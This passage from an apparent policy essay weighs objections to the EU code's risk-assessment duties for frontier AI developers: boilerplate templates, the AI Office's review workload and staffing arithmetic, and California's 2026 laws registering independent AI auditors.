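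Another objection is that open-ended duties produce boilerplate. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, has published a sample framework based largely on the EU code, with example language and placeholder sections. The framework is in the public domain, so a company could copy it, fill in the gaps and present the result as a risk assessment. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticizes the code for giving too little guidance on how to turn its requirements into a working system, which makes copying more tempting.

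A template also helps an inexperienced company start, and a regulator can ask for material that no template contains. Under the EU code, the report on each model must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation, and an explanation of how the company expects people to use the model. The AI Office can ask for more samples. The Commission's fine against Temu shows that a generic assessment can lead to a penalty, at least when the regulator has gathered its own evidence.

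The last objection is that a small regulator cannot read all these documents. How strong it is depends on how many companies the law covers. Suppose ten developers each send the AI Office four reports or updates a year, and three specialists need three weeks to review each one. That is 360 person-weeks, or eight people working 45 weeks a year. The chairs of the drafting group expected the duties to cover only five to 15 companies, and they wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. But they warned that hundreds of models could exceed the computing threshold within a few years. With 300 models and two reports a year for each, the same review would take 120 people.

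The Commission can keep the work manageable by raising the threshold as ordinary models pass it, and by comparing developers' lists and reading closely only where they differ. The chairs found that nobody at the AI Office had the job of watching the frontier of AI development. Adding reviewers would not solve this, because a reviewer who only reads what developers submit will seldom notice what they have all left out. The chairs therefore wanted a separate unit to look ahead.

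States with smaller agencies may rely on outside evaluators. California passed two laws in September 2026 to register AI auditors and set standards for them. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, the laws do not require developers to obtain an audit, but they forbid auditors to take work if a financial interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Evaluators still sign contracts with the companies they assess, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind the registration law, told Jefferson Public Radio that this can create a conflict of interest (*‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026). The state could remove much of that conflict by choosing the evaluators itself and billing developers.
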